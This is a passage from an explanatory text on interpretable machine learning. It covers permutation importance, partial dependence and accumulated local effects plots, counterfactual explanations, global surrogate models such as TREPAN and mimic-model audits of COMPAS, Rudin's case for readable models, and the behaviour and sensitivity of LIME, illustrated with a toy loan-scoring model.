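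Another option is to drop features in pairs. Hooker and Mentch call joint removal followed by retraining the most reliable check they know of, but thirty features form 435 pairs, and if three features are near-copies, removing two still leaves the third to supply the same information. Ordinary shuffling can also miss shared information. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a study of prostate cancer in which many different combinations of genes could produce the prediction, so no single gene seemed to matter much.

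Retraining also changes what the score measures. Fisher and colleagues point out that comparing two models doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance", since the training procedure is all the two models have in common. The score also reflects the randomness of training, as in the bicycle example, where the two identical temperature columns got slightly different scores.

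Hooker and Mentch found that the choice of method also changes feature rankings on real data. They trained random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values in the trained forest, but low when they shuffled them and then trained a new forest on the shuffled data. They shuffled the column rather than deleting it so that both forests had the same number of features. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which was higher in the second ranking.

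Each ranking is right for a different question. If a regulator asks whether the bank's formula uses income, the relevant score is the 0.085 from ordinary shuffling, provided that the model behaves sensibly on the unrealistic inputs. If the bank asks whether it could stop collecting data on income, the relevant score is the 0 from retraining, and the answer is yes, as long as it keeps asking about homes. Shuffling among similar rows is useful for finding out which columns give the existing model information that the others don't.

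Equally accurate models can rely on the same feature to different degrees. The formula with A and the formula with C predict equally well, but A's permutation importance is 0.085 in the first and 0 in the second. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range of reliance across all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best. If the top of the range is low, the feature is dispensable, and if the bottom is high, every good model of that type needs it.

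They applied this to COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Since they couldn't query it, they calculated how much models from a broad, flexible class could rely on race and sex while still predicting its published scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. The conclusion holds only if at least one of the accurate models in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which no one outside the company can check.

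### Curves instead of scores

All of these scores measure how much a feature affects the predictions, but not the direction or shape of the effect, such as whether the predicted price of a house rises steadily with its size or levels off. To see that, an investigator can set the feature to a series of values and plot the predictions.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve does this for one case. The investigator keeps the case's other features as they are, varies feature j and records the output each time. A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves over all cases in the data:

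PD(v) = average of f(x with j set to v)

With 1,000 cases and twenty values of the feature, either plot takes 20,000 queries.

In the loan model, a curve for income (A) has only two points. It rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for applicants with missed payments and from 0.4 to 0.9 for those with a clean record. The partial dependence rises from 0.3 to 0.7, an average effect of 0.4, but the effect for each applicant is either 0.3 or 0.5. Averaging can even hide an effect completely. If a feature raised half of the scores by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3, its partial dependence would be flat. Plotting the individual curves next to the average reveals these differences, as long as there are few enough curves to read.

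Partial dependence plots also rely on unrealistic inputs, because they assign each value of an input to every case. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from living area and number of rooms. To find the average prediction at 30 square metres, the investigator has to set every house's living area to that value, including houses with ten rooms.

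Averaging only over real houses of about 30 square metres avoids this, but small houses also have few rooms, so the plot would mix the effect of area with the effect of the number of rooms. In the loan model, such a plot would show an effect of 0.4 for home ownership, for the same reason that the conditional fill does.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method developed by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, avoids both problems. The investigator divides the feature's range into intervals. For each house in an interval, the model makes one prediction with the area set to the interval's upper end and one with it set to the lower end. The difference is due to area alone, since nothing else about the house has changed, and both versions are close to a real house. The investigator averages the differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right to form a curve. If going from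 20 to 30 square metres adds 10,000 euros on average, and from 30 to 40 adds another 6,000, the curve rises by 16,000 between 20 and 40. Finally, the investigator shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Each case is in only one interval and needs only two queries, so 1,000 cases take 2,000 queries however many intervals there are.

The chapter tests ALE on an artificial model of two strongly correlated features. The model adds the two, except in one corner where there is no data, where it always predicts 2. The partial dependence plots had steep jumps caused by that corner, while the ALE plots correctly showed straight lines. But the model's behaviour in that corner is worth knowing if it might one day receive such inputs. The chapter also notes that on real data the two plots have often looked much the same.

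ALE depends on small steps, which some features don't have. The loan model's A can only be 0 or 1, and changing it for any real applicant creates someone whose income and home don't match. Categories such as weather or season have no natural order, so the curve depends on the order the investigator chooses. The width of the intervals matters too. When Borgonovo and colleagues turned ALE's steps into two versions of an importance score, both depended on the choice of intervals, and one ranked the features of the ten-feature simulation wrongly. An ALE curve is also an average, so it can hide interactions just as partial dependence does.

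### The smallest change that flips a decision

People who have been refused a loan may care less about curves than about what would have got them accepted. A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly, for example: "If you had had a steady income, the bank would have approved your loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017, with European data protection law in mind. The investigator looks for the altered input x′ that is closest to the original x among those that get a different decision:

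minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

where t is the score needed for approval. The distance can be the number of features changed, or it can also take into account how far each one moves.

Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.4. An applicant who has no steady income, has missed payments and has no home scores 0.2 and is refused. Changing the income input raises the score to 0.5, and changing the missed-payments input raises it to 0.4. Either change is enough, so there are two smallest counterfactuals. One suggests that the bank refused the loan because of income, and the other because of missed payments.

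In its chapter *Counterfactual Explanations*, Molnar's textbook calls this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which several people give contradictory accounts of the same murder. More features make the problem worse. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are 30 ways to change one, 435 ways to change two and 4,060 ways to change three. Any number of these might flip the decision, and trying them all takes 4,525 queries.

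Extra requirements can narrow the choice, but each one is open to dispute. One is that the altered input should be realistic. In the bank's data, a steady income always comes with a home, so a realistic version of the first counterfactual has to change both A and C, which leaves the clean payment record as the only smallest counterfactual. Another requirement is that the person should be able to make the change. In the textbook chapter's example, a landlord wants to charge 1,000 euros for a flat and varies only the features she controls. The model predicts that she can get that price if she allows pets and installs better-insulated windows.

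The refused applicant can't make either change quickly. Past missed payments stay on the record, and finding a steady job would probably alter other things a real bank looks at. The investigator could instead present several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. This would reflect more accurately how many there are, but it would lose the appeal of a single short answer. If the bank sends only one, it can pick whichever true explanation it finds least embarrassing.

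A counterfactual is also specific to one model. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) starts from the observation that several classifiers often have almost equal accuracy, and a change that flips a decision in one may not flip it in another. If the bank switched to the equivalent formula that uses C, an applicant who had followed the bank's advice and found a steady job, but had not bought a home, would still score 0.2 and be refused again.

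## A simple model that imitates the whole black box

Permutation scores and partial dependence plots describe a model one feature at a time. A global surrogate imitates the whole model in a form that a person can read, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or an additive formula (a sum with one term or curve per feature). Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow physical simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that this kind of surrogate is often a black box itself.

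### Building a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

To build a global surrogate, the investigator runs the black box on a set of inputs, usually real cases, and fits a readable model to its outputs instead of the true outcomes. *ReasonX* (2026) does this in a few lines of Python that collect a neural network's predictions and fit a decision tree to them, at most three questions deep.

The next step is to measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting, because a large tree can simply memorise the ones it was fitted to. If the black box outputs decisions, the usual measure is the agreement rate:

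agreement = (number of held-out inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / n

Here f is the black box, g is the surrogate and n is the number of held-out inputs. If the black box outputs numbers, the usual measure is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

where m is the average of the black box's outputs. A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and a surrogate that gives everyone the average score has an R² of 0.

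The additive surrogate for the loan model, 0.15 + 0.4A + 0.3B, is off by 0.05 on every score, which gives an R² of 0.96. If the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.4, the surrogate also matches the model's decision for every applicant. But if the bank raises the cutoff to 0.42, the surrogate approves applicants with a clean record and no steady income, whom the bank now refuses. Agreement falls to 75%, while R² stays the same. The agreement rate can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If a bank approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95% of the time.

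Larger surrogates usually copy better but are harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the goal as minimising

misfit(g) + λ × complexity(g)

where λ sets how much fidelity the investigator will give up for a simpler surrogate. It also warns that a global surrogate can smooth over regions in which the black box behaves differently. The additive loan surrogate does exactly this, because it gives steady income the same effect for everyone.

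### TREPAN and later tree extraction

The usual way to grow a decision tree is to find the question that best separates the classes, split the data by the answer, and repeat within each part. Each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next question. Starting with 303 heart patients, a branch four questions deep contains about 19 patients on average, so the choice of the fifth question depends heavily on chance.

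A surrogate's labels come from the black box, which can label any input the investigator makes up. If the labels were real diagnoses, getting more of them would require finding more patients. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) uses this advantage in an algorithm called TREPAN. Suppose a branch contains patients over 60 with high blood pressure. TREPAN generates more patients who meet both conditions, drawing their other features at random from the training data's distributions, and has the neural network classify them. It chooses a question only after considering at least 1,000 cases, including both real and generated patients.

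TREPAN first grows the branches that many cases reach and where the tree copies the network badly. Each branch's priority is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by one minus the tree's fidelity there. TREPAN stops growing a branch when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs there get the same class from the network. In the experiments, Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 questions. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"

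They tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard tree algorithm that learned from the real outcomes.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

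Surprisingly, the trees that imitated a network predicted the real outcomes better than the trees that learned from those outcomes directly, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. The imitating trees were also smaller, averaging 10 questions for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5. Another algorithm that used the same unusual form of question, but made no queries to a network, was less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks, so the form of the questions does not explain why the imitating trees were more accurate. How closely the trees matched the network varied by task, and the promoter trees disagreed with it on about one case in seven.

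TREPAN draws each feature of its invented patients separately, which ignores correlations and can produce impossible cases, such as pregnant men. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead describe the training data as a mixture of clusters and draw new inputs from those clusters, so features that go together in the data tend to stay together. On all 12 problems, their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree algorithm. The margin was often small, but on a pendulum-control task their error was two-thirds lower.

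Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of samples per question grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. More samples therefore make the tree more stable, but not necessarily a good copy, since a tree of limited size may be unable to match the black box. When they extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk, using 2,000 samples per question, two trees had the same question in 52% of positions on average. Using ten times as many samples raised this to only 67%, so two analysts explaining the same model would still see different questions in a third of the positions.

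An investigator who can see inside the model can sometimes build a surrogate that matches it exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a random forest or a boosted model into a single tree with the same output for every input. The method finds the smallest such tree, which may still be too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

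Language models can now also write surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) let GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. The formulas it wrote had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's additive formula. But its formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance.

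### Auditing a score without queries

All these methods except the basic recipe need new queries, which the model's owner may not allow. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit that needs only a file of past cases, with each person's features, risk score and actual outcome. The auditor fits two additive models to this file, a mimic model that predicts the risk scores and an outcome model that predicts the actual outcomes. Each model has one curve per feature, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's to see where the black box assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

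Tan and colleagues first tried this on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. From 126,457 stops, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. For another score, the Chicago police released 16 features but said the score used only eight. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

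For the COMPAS reoffending scores, the number of prior offences affected predicted risk similarly in both models, but the mimic model assigned more risk to African Americans and to women than the outcomes supported, and less to white people and to 18- and 19-year-olds. However, these scores were harder to copy. The mimic model's typical error was about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 more people to the data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

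Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the file. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other audited scores. The result for race is weak evidence about the COMPAS formula, because race may be a proxy for information the file leaves out. It is better evidence that people who look alike in the file get different scores depending on their race. Tan and colleagues include protected features in the mimic model to detect bias even in a score that does not use them.

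### Perfect fidelity and the wrong feature

A surrogate can name the wrong feature even when the file is complete. Suppose an investigator fits a tree to the loan model's scores, and the tree asks first about home ownership (C) and then about missed payments (B). It has four possible answers:

| | Missed payments | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| No home | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Owns a home | 0.5 | 0.9 |

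Like the version of the loan formula with C in place of A, the tree gives every real applicant exactly the right score, so its R² on held-out applicants is 1, even though the bank's formula never uses home ownership.

The investigator can find the mistake with one query about an applicant with a steady income, a clean record and no home. The bank's formula gives 0.9 and the tree gives 0.4. To establish that home ownership never matters, the investigator needs to query the four combinations in which income and home ownership don't match. With thirty features there are too many combinations to try, but the investigator can take a sample of real applicants, switch only the home-ownership value and check whether any score changes.

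All of these queries use unrealistic inputs. TREPAN makes such queries because it draws features separately, but it doesn't need them to choose its first question if it already has 1,000 real cases. At a bank with long records, that question could still be about home ownership. An auditor who has only a file of COMPAS scores can't make these queries.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues against using surrogates for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misinforms people about the other 10%, and someone who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it on the rest. If a surrogate always agrees with the black box, people can use it instead.

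The first half of the argument is stronger for individual decisions than for a general description. A refused applicant deserves the actual reason, and a 10% chance of a wrong one is hard to defend. But an analyst can still learn something useful from the additive surrogate, such as that income and payment record raise loan scores by roughly 0.4 and 0.3. Anyone with query access can also run both models on a particular applicant to see whether the surrogate is wrong. That only checks the output, though, and a surrogate can give the right output while using different features. Rudin considers this a more important problem and suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

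Whether a surrogate can replace the model depends on which inputs the two agree on. The home-ownership tree could replace the bank's formula today without changing anyone's score. But if tenants with steady incomes began to apply, the tree would give them lower scores than the formula does.

Rudin also describes practical problems. People who suspect an error have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. Users of a black box may also not know what it leaves out. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this won't know to consider it separately. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, most forms will contain an error.

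As an alternative, Rudin presents a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist in many fields. Limited data usually allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, and a large enough set of these probably includes a simple one. Whether one exists for a given problem is still an empirical question.

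### When the black box belongs to someone else

A defendant or a journalist can't replace COMPAS with three rules, however accurate the rules are. Rudin recognises this and blames incentives, since a company that charges for each prediction has no reason to publish a model that fits on an index card. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal of Rudin's would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are. The number of black boxes the ban would remove depends on how much more accurate they are than readable models.

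### How much accuracy a readable model costs

For data in tables, Rudin thinks the performance gap between simple and complex models is often negligible when the features are meaningful, and there is good evidence for this. Molnar and colleagues cite work by David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, two readable models and two black boxes ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with scores between 0.789 and 0.794 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

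Readable models compare less favourably when results are averaged over many datasets, and the gap has grown. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the October 2026 standings on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The best results now come from tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. The best readable method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with a curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features.

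| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo measures how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). For each method, the last column shows how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, on average. By either measure, the EBM is fairly close to boosted trees but far behind the foundation model. Boosted trees were the type of black box that British financial firms used most in 2024.

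The gap between simple models and black boxes also varies widely between datasets, which an average doesn't show. *XNNTab* (2025) compares black boxes with logistic regression and decision trees on seven datasets, using a score that runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best black box scored 0.716. On another, the better of the two simple models scored 0.448 and the best black box scored 0.638. But a new type of network, which the paper presents as fully interpretable, scored 0.634 on that second dataset.

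An organisation therefore has to measure the gap on its own data, using more than one readable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were usually best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions.

Rudin would object that benchmarks like TabArena use fixed datasets, so they can't measure how much a readable model helps analysts find and fix problems in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

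Individual pixels in an image mean little, so researchers have to build readable steps into a neural network. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. Concept bottleneck models first detect named concepts, then classify the image using only those concepts. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that its version trailed two black-box methods by 3.45% and 2.44%. It also found that such models can be accurate even when their concepts are 512 random words, so good accuracy does not show that the concepts mean anything.

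Some researchers close the gap by adding unnamed units, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that part of the prediction then bypasses the readable concepts. Its own method trains the readable model to imitate an opaque one, much as TREPAN does. For open-ended text, no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model, so Rudin's proposed ban would not apply.

### When the black box is what needs checking

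The accuracy gap does not matter to a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's current model treats women unfairly. An equally accurate readable model might treat women differently, so studying it would not answer the question. A surrogate can help the regulator form suspicions to check on the bank's model itself.

Liu and Yang's experiment shows why the checking matters. They planted one flaw in each of 24 of their stroke models, such as a reversed risk factor or a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra looked for problems while writing its surrogates and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for those kinds found all 24 flaws. But of the problems GPT-6 Astra reported that Liu and Yang could check, 15% were not found in the models, and many others were real but tiny.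 Liu and Yang recommend that a program test every reported problem with further queries before a person reads the list. These tests require no data on patient outcomes.

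## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

A global surrogate has to fit every case, but an investigator who wants to explain only one prediction can fit a surrogate to inputs that resemble that case, even if it fits poorly elsewhere. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the best-known method of this kind. It creates the similar inputs by removing random sets of features from the case.

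### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, L measures how badly g copies f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. The proximity kernel π gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to x. The surrogate can be any readable model, but Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of features.

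These features don't have to be the ones the black box uses. A text classifier may convert each word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME instead describes the text with a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means a word is present and 0 means it is missing. For a photograph, each entry stands for a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and 0 means the patch has been greyed out. In the steps below, z′ is the row of ones and zeros, and z is the text or image it describes.

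1. Pick a random number of words or patches to remove, then pick at random which ones. This gives z′.
2. Build the altered input z and query the black box for f(z).
3. Calculate the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times.
5. Choose K features with the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights. A heavy penalty keeps every weight at zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the formula, and the selection stops when there are K of them.
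6. Fit the K chosen features again without the penalty, minimising the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² over all N inputs. The weights in g are the explanation.

Ω is zero for explanations with up to K features and infinite beyond that, so it acts as a limit of K features. With N = 5,000, explaining one prediction on a laptop in 2016 took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image classifier.

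The altered inputs are often quite different from the original. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that the software is equally likely to remove any number of a text's distinct words, so it removes about half of them on average. A text that has lost half its words still has a weight of about 0.5 at the default kernel width. The weight drops to about 0.02 only when 90% of the words are gone.

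### One applicant, two kernels

Suppose that, for the applicant who scored 0.9, the investigator varies only A (steady income) and B (no missed payments), replaces removed features with zero, and halves an input's weight for each feature removed. There are only four possible inputs, so the investigator doesn't need to sample.

| A | B | Score | Weight | LIME's fit | Fit with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
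| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.878 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.15 |

The weighted fit is 0.111 + 0.433A + 0.333B, so the scores are 0.433 for income and 0.333 for the payment record. With equal weights, the fit is 0.15 + 0.4A + 0.3B, which is the global surrogate from the previous section. As the kernel narrows and the weights of the altered inputs shrink towards zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out drops of 0.5 and 0.4.

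The kernel therefore determines how much of the joint 0.2 LIME assigns to each feature. Nothing in the loan model favors one kernel over another, because the effect of income is either 0.5 or 0.3, depending on the payment record, and never 0.433. LIME's fit is still close, with a weighted R² of 0.97, so a high R² doesn't guarantee that any single score matches the effect of an actual change.

### The version for tables

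A column such as age can't be present or absent, so LIME treats tables differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method for numerical columns. LIME divides each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. To make an altered row, it picks a bin at random for every column, then draws a value within that bin from a bell curve fitted to the data there. An entry in z′ is 1 if the new value is in the same bin as the original, and 0 otherwise. The explanation refers to ranges, such as "age between 28 and 37", and the distance depends on how many columns have changed bins.

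This procedure needs some data to calculate the bins, so queries alone aren't enough. It also draws each column separately, so even a strong correlation between two columns in the real data is missing from the altered rows.

The kernel is also very wide. According to *LIME*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. At that width, a row that differs from the original in every column still has a weight of about 0.4, so the fit is not very local.

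### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose important features they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME's explanations, also ten words long, recovered over 90% of the words that the models used. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. This is the masking problem from leave-one-out, and removing random sets of words reduces it. The test covered only simple models and didn't check whether LIME gave the words the right weights.

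Another experiment used a classifier that told apart posts from two internet newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on the usual test posts. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, and tested both classifiers on web pages about the two subjects.

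| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the usual test would have chosen the worse classifier. Workers recruited online, who knew a little about religion but were not machine-learning experts, usually chose the better one after seeing explanations of six posts. They also chose well with explanations made by removing one word at a time, but did better with LIME's. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how well people would choose from the posts and predictions alone.

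Workers also chose the better classifier more often when the six posts were selected to cover the important words than when they were picked at random. The selection method gave each word an importance based on its weights across all the explanations, then repeatedly added the post whose explanation covered the most remaining importance. In a follow-up, other workers marked words for deletion from the original classifier, and after three rounds of about four minutes each, it was much more accurate on the web pages.

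In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. Then they showed the students the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

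| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since the rise from 12 to 25 is too large to explain by a second look at ten pictures. But the students never saw a good classifier, so the loss of trust could mean that explanations made them more discerning or just more suspicious. The planted flaw also suited the method, because snow fills whole patches of a picture and anyone can see that it isn't part of a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is in every patch, so removing patches can't reveal it.

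### What LIME computes

Random sampling makes LIME hard to analyse, but as the number of samples grows, its scores settle on fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for these values for the default version for tables. It is simplest when the kernel is so wide that all samples have equal weight. With b bins per column, the score of feature j is

b/(b − 1) × (average f when j is in its original bin − average f over all samples)

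Each loan feature has two values, so b = 2. The model's output averages 0.7 when A = 1 and 0.5 overall, which gives 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4, the same result as the fit with equal weights.

The full formula has some reassuring consequences. A feature that the model doesn't use, such as home ownership in the loan model, gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. If a model is a sum of smaller models, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. For linear models with 10 and 20 features, scores averaged over 100 runs closely matched the formula's predictions.

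LIME's scores depend only on which bins the case falls into, so two people in the same bins get the same explanation even if the black box gives them different predictions. If a person's value moves slightly across the edge of a bin, the explanation can change greatly. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this sensitivity may be why an earlier study found that LIME's explanations of nearly identical cases varied so much.

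The number of bins can reduce a feature's score to zero. In a linear model, LIME's score for a feature is the model's weight times the gap between the mean of the case's bin and the mean of the other bins. For example, suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the case has a value of 1. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the case is in the third bin, so the gap is about 3.3. With five bins, the case is in the middle bin, which has a mean of 0, and the other bins also average 0. The score is then zero however large the model's weight is. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed four bins to five in a model with ten such features, all ten scores dropped to nearly zero.

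They regard this as a defect, though a zero is reasonable if the question is whether the feature's value pushes the prediction above or below the average. In a linear model, a value in the middle of the range does neither. But most people would read the zero as meaning that the model ignores the feature.

### Why the answers vary

Two runs of LIME on the same case can give different scores because they draw different samples. More queries reduce this variation, so the problem is mainly how many queries an investigator can run. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores for text converge given enough samples, but the number their proof requires includes a factor of exp(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. LIME needs far fewer samples in practice, but an investigator can't use the theorem to determine whether 5,000 are enough.

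LIME's explanation depends on the kernel width, no matter how many queries the investigator makes. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of reversal in a model trained on wine data. An investigator who tests only one width would not know that the sign could change.

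In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show that LIME can give a score of zero to a feature the model uses. They explained the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with a version of LIME that measures distances between the actual values instead of counting changed bins. The two features have equal and opposite weights in the model, but at a width of 1 their scores were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's score was zero. This fault doesn't affect the default software, where the width makes no difference to the explanation of a linear model.

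A narrow kernel makes the explanation more local, but it gives most samples almost no weight, so the fit depends on the few that happen to be close. In LIME's version for tabular data, the scores also shrink towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths, which make the explanation steadier but less local.

Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem. In an example with a single feature and a curved prediction, the slope at one point comes out positive, negative or flat depending on the neighbourhood's width. Molnar advises trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense, but admits this is unsatisfactory. If the purpose is to find out whether the model has learned something senseless, an investigator who adjusts the width until the explanation looks plausible may hide the fault that LIME was supposed to reveal.

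For images, LIME's scores also depend on how the image is divided into patches. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for models whose output changes smoothly, a patch's score is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. An integrated gradient measures a pixel's influence by adding up the model's sensitivity to it along a path from a blank image to the real one. Moving the boundary between two patches therefore moves some pixels' contributions from one patch's score to the other's. For example, if a boundary splits a dog's head into two patches, each may rank below one large patch of grass.

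A linear surrogate can also fail if the black box is too nonlinear, even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may then be no faithful linear explanation, and suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits the samples. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME has difficulty finding the locally important features of a model that follows different rules in different regions. If a neighbourhood spans two regions, the surrogate blends their rules.

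### Better samples

Researchers have published dozens of variants of LIME, which Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey in *Which LIME should I trust?* Most variants change the surrogate, the distance or the sampling method, according to *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026). S-LIME, for example, uses a statistical test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs.

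*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) shows how much the samples matter. It explained 250 predictions about census data with LIME's own sampling and with other schemes. One alternative, joint sampling, keeps the combinations of values that occur in real rows, while another shuffles every column separately.

| | LIME's sampling | Joint sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that an anomaly detector flagged | 35.9% | 4.2% |
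| Average error at the case being explained | 0.089 | 0.043 |
| Surrogate outputs below 0 or above 1 | 18.1% | 3.6% |

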